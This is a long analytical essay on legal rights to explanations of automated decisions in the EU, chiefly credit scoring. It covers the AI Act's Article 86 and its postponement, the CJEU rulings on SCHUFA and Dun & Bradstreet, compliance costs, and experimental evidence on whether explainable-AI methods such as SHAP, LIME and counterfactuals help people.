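| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The borrower | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | November 20, 2026 |

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone ones by purpose, such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance. Other high-risk systems are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

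If the car loan applicant lived in Munich, Article 13 would require the vendor to design its model so that the bank could interpret the scores, and to supply instructions covering the model's purpose, accuracy and limits. The instructions must also describe the model's ability to explain its outputs, but only "where applicable", so a vendor might argue that a model without this ability can still comply. Article 13 would not require the vendor or the bank to tell the applicant anything.

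The Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to write into national law, gives further rights to a consumer who is refused a loan. If she asks, the bank must clearly explain its assessment to her, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have the bank review the refusal.

A bank must tell an applicant that it used automated processing, but it only has to explain the decision if she asks, so its costs depend on how many people ask. If a bank refuses 100,000 people a year and each explanation takes €50 of staff time, it spends €50,000 when 1% of them ask and €5 million when they all do. A bank that expects few requests has little reason to invest in good explanations. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer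 groups, asks for guidelines that would have firms explain significant decisions without waiting for a request.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires firms to disclose that they use AI, not to explain its decisions. For example, they must tell people that they are talking to a chatbot and label deepfakes. The law firm Cooley notes that this duty kept its original date of August 2, 2026, although older systems had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. A bank can satisfy Article 50 with a one-sentence notice in its chatbot, without telling an applicant why it refused her.

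### Two refused customers

The GDPR right applies only to a decision based solely on automated processing, so a company has a reason to say that somebody else made the decision. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, about her data. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in general terms, but refused to reveal which factors went into the score and how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

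In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried about a gap in protection, because a lender usually can't explain a bureau's score, and the bureau, which can, would otherwise have no duty to explain it to the applicant. The ruling puts that duty on the bureau, even though its paying customer is the lender.

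A lender may still avoid the GDPR duty if its staff weigh the score against other evidence, and a refused applicant would struggle to show that the staff simply followed the score. As Górski points out, the duty in the Consumer Credit Directive applies much more easily, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing.

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her uncreditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company later gave her information showing that her credit was very good. It told her little about its method except that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

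An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce its decision, and she had to sue again. The next court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to her. The expert listed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert said the company should also give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used that formula.

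The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she instead has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. If the operator relied on a different assessment from the one she received, the company must also explain the difference.

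The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, in which Dun & Bradstreet tells her how much the result would have changed with different data. The company might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at another address. The expert's examples of relevant data also included date of birth and sex, which she could contest but not change.

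Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. A regulator or judge can therefore check whether an explanation matches what the company computed, even when the customer cannot.

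Few customers will pursue a case that far. This ruling came more than five years after she first won, and the disputed contract would have cost her €120 a year. The ruling probably matters more to scoring companies, which can no longer withhold their methods from a judge by claiming a trade secret.

### What happened to Article 86

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. It moved the start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The postponement covers Article 13 and the duty to tell people when a firm uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

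The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act, so the article keeps its original date of August 2, 2026, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But Article 86 only applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A firm could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to its system. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which has not been suspended.

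Another provision would probably defeat her argument. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Every system in use today will have been on the market before those dates. So Article 86 seems to be in force but does not yet seem to entitle anyone to an explanation, although a court could read it differently.

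Article 86's right to an explanation will have limited reach even after December 2027, at least in lending. Annex III lists credit scoring, and in a manual for an Austrian ministry, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center (2025) gives it as an example of where the right may arise. But Article 86(3) grants the right only where no other EU law provides it. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right to an explanation does. Górski goes further and thinks Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it.

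Górski's conclusion is right for the car loan but a little too broad for credit in general. A self-employed plumber who borrows to buy a work van is not a consumer under the directive. If a loan officer reads his score and accounts and then decides for herself, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR does not entitle him to an explanation. Article 86 would then give him a right he has nowhere else. That right could matter even more in hiring, where people often make the final choice with the help of software.

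The penalties for breaching Article 86 are also weaker. A company that ignores a request under the GDPR risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching a list of specific duties. Article 86 is not on that list, and the 2026 amendments added other duties but not this one. Member states can set their own penalties, so the expected cost of ignoring a request will depend on where the firm is.

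### What firms buy to comply

The best-known official estimate of compliance costs comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues. They put the cost of meeting the proposed requirements at about €29,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Of this, about €10,700 was for making the system robust and accurate, about €7,800 for human oversight, and only about €3,600 for providing information to users. A firm without a quality management system would have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

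At €60 an hour, €3,600 pays for 60 hours. That is enough to write decent instructions for a credit model, but hardly enough to find out why a neural network ranks applicants as it does. The Commission's impact assessment gave a lower total of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Such estimates depend heavily on how much of the work a careful firm would do anyway. They also predate Article 86, which was not in the Commission's proposal. The regulation that postponed the duties cites the risk of a significant increase in costs but gives no figures.

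Technical standards may influence spending more than the Act does. A provider that follows a harmonized European standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers, so firms will tend to buy whatever the standard requires. Vendors will sell templates if it requires a document describing how to interpret a score, but they will have to run tests with users if it requires evidence that users interpret scores correctly. *Bias Baked In*, a 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that more than half the members of the committee writing these standards came from companies or consultancies. This resembles Edelman's account of how American employers came to supply part of the law's content. People from industry may also know best what can be tested, however.

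The standards are late, which was one of the main official reasons for the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission must now request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product law, so that a medical device maker can follow a single set. In the meantime, firms can pay an auditor to certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how an organization runs its AI projects, but it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act or explain individual decisions, such as why an applicant was refused a loan.

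Buyers can demand more than this by contract. The EU has published model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, based on terms the city of Amsterdam developed in 2018. Under the version for high-risk systems, the supplier must help the public body explain individual decisions to the people affected, including by naming the key factors and the changes in the input that would have led to a different result. The Court of Justice later suggested much the same counterfactual, and Amsterdam was asking for explanations of this kind before the AI Act existed. But the clauses are voluntary, and nobody publishes a count of the contracts that include them.

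The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on what information those suppliers will share. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty subject to fines. A bank that builds its own scoring system around a bought model will therefore be in a stronger position to ask the vendor for details, but only once the postponed duties start.

Ouren Kuiper and colleagues interviewed staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021). The banks and supervisors disagreed about how much of an AI system a bank should be able to explain. Górski concludes from the study that banks tend to prefer simple models that are accurate enough, and use their readability mainly to improve the models and support their own developers.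 He says this matches his own experience. If this is typical, European banks pay for explainable models to help their own staff understand them, and customers benefit only indirectly.

SCHUFA may be an exception. In 2025 it announced a new score based on 12 criteria, with points that consumers could look up and add together, to replace scores that had drawn on far more information. No court had ordered the change, and the company had faced years of public criticism as well as legal pressure, so the ruling against it is probably only part of the cause. But the company was clearly moving to a model that its customers can understand, which goes well beyond adding an explanation to the old one.

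### Spending that waits for a deadline

The postponement of the legal deadline is a useful test of how much of the demand for explanations comes from the law. A firm that wanted explanations for its own purposes would have no reason to stop buying them just because the deadline had moved.

A vendor that complies only because it has to gains a fair amount by waiting. Suppose compliance costs €300,000 at the start and €60,000 a year after that, and the vendor pays 8% a year for its capital. Delaying the initial expense for 16 months saves about €29,000 in financing costs and avoids €80,000 in running costs. The vendor also has more time to see what the standards require, which lowers the risk of buying the wrong thing.

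The exemption for older systems could benefit the vendor even more. If the vendor launches its model in November 2027 and never changes the design significantly, the high-risk duties may never apply to it. The exception is a system intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The regulation's preamble extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. A credit model gets worse as borrowers' habits change, so a lender could not rely on the exemption forever. It isn't clear whether retraining the same model on new data counts as a significant change. Until that is settled, firms have a reason to launch early and then leave the model alone.

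Firms also had more than eight months' warning before the original deadline, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, although the final text appeared only nine days before that deadline. A firm that kept spending through the spring of 2026 either wanted what it was buying, doubted that the delay would pass or was too cautious to rely on it. Firms that stopped spending were proved right when the delay passed, and may well expect another as December 2027 approaches.

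There are no public figures on how much spending stopped. According to Cooley, both industry and member states had raised concerns about the timetable, which shows that firms valued the extra time. This is weak evidence that they don't value explanations, because even a firm keen to provide them would dislike having to prove that it met an unfinished standard. Cooley, which sells compliance advice, tells clients to keep preparing. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly give Brussels more time. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, and a delay doesn't reduce them.

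Comparing industries could help distinguish between these explanations. Lenders had to prepare for the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, whatever happened to the AI Act. Vendors of hiring software had no second deadline, and many of their products leave the final decision to a person, which keeps them outside the GDPR right. If these vendors cut their spending on explanations after November 2025 and comparable vendors of credit models did not, the AI Act deadline was probably the main reason for the spending. If both groups kept spending, buyers probably wanted explanations for their own reasons.

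### Whether technical methods can satisfy these duties

In a well-known 2017 article, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions. Soon afterwards, she and two co-authors proposed counterfactual explanations, which companies could offer without disclosing how their models work. The Court of Justice has since held that the GDPR does contain a right to an explanation, and has gone some way toward accepting counterfactuals.

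Lower courts have started to order particular calculations. In 2025 a regional court in Bayreuth ordered a German credit bureau to disclose how it had weighted each piece of data, and what the score would have been without each one (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Explainability*). The order is admirably specific, but removing one piece of data at a time can mislead. The earlier applicant's heavy debts and recent default would each lead to a refusal, so removing only one would not change the decision. The bureau could then truthfully tell her that neither made a difference. A counterfactual that changed both at once would show her why she was refused.

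In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which explanation methods suit which articles of the Act. They rated ten common methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation names only inputs that mattered and whether it stays the same for similar cases. Their legal expert then decided which properties each article requires. For example, Article 86 requires a short explanation of a single decision after it is made, while Article 11 requires technical documentation that describes the whole model in detail.

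To get a score for an article, they divide the ratings by 5, average them within each of three groups, and then average the groups. Properties that the law requires only in part get half weight. Their ratings give these results under Article 86 for SHAP, for a counterfactual method called DiCE, and for LIME:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
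| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first of the ten, and also ranks first for Articles 11 and 13. The poor result for LIME agrees with FinRegLab's tests on complex credit models. Sovrano and colleagues found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings.

The ranking depends much more on the ratings. DiCE trails SHAP largely because it got 1 out of 5 for stability, as separate runs can produce different counterfactuals. If it had received a 4, its overall score would also be 0.80. A lender can partly solve this by fixing the software's random seed and keeping the result on file, although two similar applicants might still get different advice. SHAP's rating of 4 assumes that the lender keeps the same reference group. Changing that group can alter the main reason for a refusal. The researchers got their first ratings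 from ChatGPT and changed every one after checking the literature, so the final numbers reflect their own judgment. They state that a high score does not prove compliance.

An earlier review, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), was less optimistic. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues compared the explanations required by data protection law, product safety and liability law, and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each field needs explanations with different properties and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements of any field. The main weaknesses were poor fidelity and the lack of a reliable measure of how confident one should be in an explanation. This conflicts less than it seems to with the later paper, which ranks the available methods rather than judging whether the best of them is good enough.

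Both problems matter more when lenders and applicants want different things, and Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that they often do. The company can choose among several defensible explanations of one decision, which also made steering possible in the advertising example. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells an applicant to earn more but omits another counterfactual that would have revealed an unlawful pattern. A better algorithm would not remove this choice, but a rule that fixed the method and the reference group in advance would limit it.

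Bauer and colleagues also describe a possible conflict within the GDPR. To run SHAP, a lender needs other people's records for the reference group. Under the GDPR, a company that wants to reuse data it collected for another purpose has to show that the new use is compatible with the old one. A lender could therefore break one part of the regulation while trying to obey another. The Bayreuth court did not discuss this, but it would make little sense to order such calculations if they were illegal.

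Górski's objection is more basic. He thinks the law should require a justification for a system's result, whereas technical explanations describe how the system reached it. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and show how her conclusion follows from them, not describe what happened in her brain. A Polish judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert said so, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score shouldn't be able to just cite the score.

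In a technical explanation of the car loan decision, the bank might tell the applicant that card utilization added 12 percentage points to her predicted risk. In a justification, it would tell her that the law allows it to lend only if she is likely to repay, that her existing debts already take 45% of her income, above its 40% limit, and that she can ask an employee to check the figures. She could do much more with the justification. Górski finds support in the wording of the Consumer Credit Directive, which calls for the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He also cites studies in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of explanation software.

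A bank could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with what its model computed. If the model refused an applicant because of her address, a letter about her debts would be a compliance artifact, and harder to recognize as one than a chart of attributions. Courts accept reasons that a judge writes after deciding, partly because another court can test them on appeal, but usually nobody examines a bank's letter. The Court of Justice also required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", which seems to rule out a justification that ignores the model. Górski does not really disagree, because despite his paper's title he wants the right to cover both a technical explanation and a legal justification.

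A readable scorecard makes it easier to provide both, because its points are exactly what the model computed and an employee can defend them to a customer. Sovrano and colleagues compared only methods for explaining black boxes, so they left such models out. If a scorecard is nearly as accurate as a black box, using it may be a lender's cheapest way to comply.

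## Whether people who receive explanations decide better

An explanation can meet a legal standard and still leave its reader unable to predict the model's output, detect its errors, or contest or change its decision. Researchers have run many experiments on these abilities, but few with refused applicants. Most test whether people working with an AI decide more accurately when they also see an explanation, which is a slightly different question.

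The latest combined estimate favors explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The same researchers' 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found no significant benefit from explanations. Max Schemmer and colleagues also found no significant benefit in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), which compared AI predictions with and without explanations.

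The new result is weaker evidence than you would expect from its p-value alone. It compares different experiments, so the ones with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they left out simple predictive models, which would include most credit scores. An explanation from a language model also usually contains facts and arguments about the case, which a reader can learn from even if the explanation misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

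In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, so much of the potential gain goes unused. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two older studies and estimated that people who made full use of the explanations could have raised their accuracy by roughly 10% in one and 15% in the other. In the study on detecting deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

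### Predicting the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people across several experiments to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Only some participants could see the model's formula. Those who saw a formula with only two inputs were the best at predicting the model's estimates, but they were no better at following the model when it was right. Participants who could see the formula were also worse at correcting a large mistake the model made about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted them.

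Most lenders' explanations are less complete than a formula. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much errors in explanations matter. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with a highlight over the part that supposedly determined the class. Depending on the group, the highlight overlapped the part that actually determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 new charts.

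Participants predicted less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A vendor's small lead on a fidelity test may therefore make no difference to readers. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance, and a few of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct, so asking readers whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing them. Every group saw highlights, so the study did not measure how much better they were than no highlights.

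### Noticing that the model is wrong

The best-known medical test is *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*. Clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps over the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

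Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points:

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which allows for a useful effect but rules out full recovery. The fault was visible in the heatmaps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician had to notice this, realize that bone density has little to do with pneumonia, and overrule the model.

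Later trials tested other kinds of explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten British clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations showed which parts of earlier scans the new one resembled. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with them, though the group's average confidence rose slightly. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its predictions.

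Explanations can look more useful than they are when a study compares explained AI only with no AI at all. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of the studies it reviews, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with it, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a gain of six points from "explainable AI", but the predictions alone account for more than five of them.

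The most encouraging trial used explanations written in ordinary language. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked without AI, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy.

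Part of the 7.2 points came from better answers. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The reasoning format stayed ahead after a statistical adjustment for this, but it had no significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was right or every format was wrong. They suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors, but radiologists in both groups accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with wrong explanations, which gives this little support. The reasoning may instead have helped by making radiologists more likely to accept correct answers.

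*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a smaller study of genetic syndromes, provides tentative evidence in the other direction. Correct predictions raised clinicians' confidence more when they came with an explanation, and wrong predictions lowered it more, but the standard errors were large.

Some researchers have concluded that explanations are the wrong tool for catching errors. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation describes how a model works, not how the world works, and that experts should instead check a system's predictions directly. The clinical trials mostly support them, but checking predictions against past records would have missed the pneumonia model's rule about asthma.

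### Readers who work with models

At regulated firms, most people who read explanations have more practice than a clinician seeing a heatmap for the first time. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, on 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from datasets on credit, income, maternal health and real payment fraud. Each analyst saw some cases without an explanation and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The versions differ mainly in what they substitute for a missing input. The screen showed a bar chart and reason codes, much as commercial software does.

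No version significantly improved accuracy. With the best one, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. An analyst who is normally right 80% of the time would then be right about 83% of the time, but the margin of error runs from roughly 77% to 87%. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by between 49% and 58%. The standard computer tests of explanations, including fidelity, did not predict which ones analysts would find clear. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want these results.

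The confidence finding also affects how to read studies of preference. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), expert underwriters preferred the loan explanations of a specially trained language model to those of a model without that training, partly because they were clearer and inspired more trust. A lender might reasonably buy the preferred version, but underwriters who trust an explanation more could also miss more errors.

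People who build models make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues had 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a readable additive model to examine a dataset with planted faults, such as missing ages replaced by the average age. The researchers then surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some noticed an odd pattern and invented a reason for it. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) adds that people who have spent a long time on a model are more inclined to accept explanations that match what they already believed.

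Bank validators are in a better position, at least in principle. They did not build the model, they may have weeks instead of an hour or two, and they can withhold approval. But no published experiment seems to have given validators models with planted faults and compared how many they find with and without explanations. A large bank could run one fairly cheaply.

### Two accurate explanations of one refusal

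Even a skilled reader faces the problem that two methods can each be right about the same model and rank its inputs differently. Suppose a model predicts an applicant's chance of default, in percentage points, by adding three parts:

- 4 points for everyone;
- 0.3 points for each percent of her card limits that she has used, up to 60%, and nothing more above that;
- 2 points for each recent inquiry.

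She has used 90% of her limits and has four inquiries, so her predicted risk is 4 + 18 + 8 = 30%. The bank accepts anyone below 25%. It compares her with a typical accepted borrower, who has used 10% of their limits and has one inquiry, for a risk of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9%.

| Input | Share of the 21-point gap (SHAP) | Effect of a small improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 15 points | 0 |
| Inquiries | 6 points | −2 points for one fewer inquiry |

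SHAP ranks utilization first. A method that varies her data only slightly, as LIME can, ranks inquiries first and gives utilization no weight, because moving from 90% to 85% doesn't change the result. A counterfactual could be cutting her utilization to 43%, or waiting until three of her inquiries have dropped off her report. This model is about as simple as a credit model can be, and none of the methods is wrong. They answer different questions, but a reader who sees one chart is unlikely to know which question it answers.

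Explanations also differ between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models give systematically different attributions even when their predictions are identical. A bank that replaces one with the other could therefore change the reasons in its letters without changing any decisions.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. Suppose a reader knows only that the model is a decision tree, which may be of any size, and receives the SHAP values for one applicant. For any set of decisions about other applicants chosen at random, some tree would make those decisions and still produce the same SHAP values for the first applicant. The explanation therefore doesn't help her predict another decision. If she also knows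 that the tree is shallow, the SHAP values do rule out some possibilities.

The proof covers every possible tree, and a real lender's model is less arbitrary than that. *InstaSHAP* (2025) suggests that the lender check by training a readable additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the complex model, SHAP can generally be trusted there. This advice is sensible, but it somewhat weakens the case for buying SHAP, because a lender that passes the check could use the readable model instead.

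### Hiding a forbidden input

So far the lender has been honest. Dylan Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), showed how a dishonest one could hide its use of race or sex. The trick relies on the artificial applicants that both methods create, many of whom look unlike anybody real. The dishonest lender builds its model in three parts:

1. A detector guesses whether an application is real or artificial.
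2. If it seems real, a discriminatory rule makes the decision.
3. If it seems artificial, a harmless rule makes the decision.

A developer can build a model that decides real cases by a discriminatory rule while the explanation mostly describes a harmless one. In tests on data about German borrowers and American defendants, this worked against two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, though more thoroughly against LIME.

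No lender is publicly known to have done this, and one that did would leave incriminating code behind. An examiner could also detect it without relying on explanations, by comparing approval rates for real men and women with similar finances. The more common danger is probably a model that uses an address as a stand-in for race. An accurate attribution would list the address, and the reader would have to realize that it stood in for race.

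### What would show that a decision was wrong

An applicant still has difficulty contesting a refusal even if the explanation is honest and every method agrees. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an attribution usually does not show what would happen if somebody changed an input in the real world. It also does not show whether the prediction was right.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what an explanation can show about a decision. Suppose an applicant for a car loan learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She may well be right to think that no sensible model would behave this way, but she can conclude only that the model's estimates are wrong for somebody similar to her. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, and the decision about her could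 still be correct. The three researchers prove similar limits for counterfactuals and for anchors, which are rules that nearly always produce the same decision.

They propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank to reverse its decision by its own standards:

- **Equally good models disagree about her.** Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, changing only arbitrary settings, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her. Her data can justify only one of these answers. If it justifies refusal, 30 models are wrong, and if it justifies approval, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.
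- **The bank has false information about her.** She shows that a recorded default belongs to someone else, and the model approves her once the record is correct.
- **The bank ignored something important.** She has a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the model has no input for.

None of these is an explanation in the usual sense. The first requires the bank to train extra models, and the second works best if she can see her data and try other values in the model. Banks have reason to resist because applicants could use that access to game the score. The proposal rests on proofs and argument, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would help real applicants win more disputes.

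Counterfactuals are especially weak against false data, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls them an inefficient way to detect it. If the applicant's file contains somebody else's default, the bank could truthfully tell her that she would have been approved with lower card balances. She might spend a year paying them down and never learn about the default. An attribution that named the default would help her much more, because she would know at once that the default wasn't hers.

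Even someone who finds an error may be unable to get it corrected. Legal scholar Rebecca Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. He had the time and motivation to check every answer in his report, and he found that an official had answered one question about him incorrectly. The company kept the weights secret and he could not rerun the model, so he could not show how much the answer affected his score, and nobody corrected it. He eventually won parole without a corrected score.

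There is better evidence that explanations help people change a decision than that they help people contest one. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer had people play an online game in which they chose plants to feed imaginary animals, and a model determined how fast the herd grew. Players who were regularly shown which diet would have worked better outperformed players who received no explanation. They could follow the advice immediately, at no cost, and soon see the result. A borrower who has been refused a loan may need a year and several thousand dollars to act on the reasons she is given, and in the FinRegLab tests the stated reasons often had little in common with the changes that would have led to approval.

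### Faults that explanations exposed

The classic example of explanations helping people involves a wolf classifier that relied on snow. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), deliberately trained it badly and showed ten of its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each picture had influenced it, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no separate control group, and a second look alone might have helped a little, but the change is too large for that to explain most of it. The students already knew that models can learn such shortcuts, and snow is easy to recognize.

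A second famous discovery, that a classifier recognized horses partly by a photographer's watermark, has turned out to be less straightforward. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined the classifier in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), after an attribution method had highlighted the watermark. *Feature salience* (2026), by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, recreated the situation with pictures of cats and dogs. One group of models learned from data in which 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a watermark. A second group learned from data in which the watermark was equally common on both, and a third from data without it.

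All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave that area, while the model's training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter produced similar maps. The method might therefore have highlighted the horse watermark even if the classifier had ignored it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues were still right about their classifier, because they tested what the map showed. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labeled it a horse. Clark and colleagues could also expose the shortcut without attribution. Given one picture of a dog and one of a cat, their first group of models gave the dog the higher dog score 92% of the time when the pictures were like those in training, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

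Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021) that models that seemed excellent at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Attribution maps pointed to the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, and to the position of the patient's shoulders. The researchers then edited the images and confirmed that these features changed the predictions. The test on other hospitals' X-rays could not have shown them which features to investigate, as the maps did.

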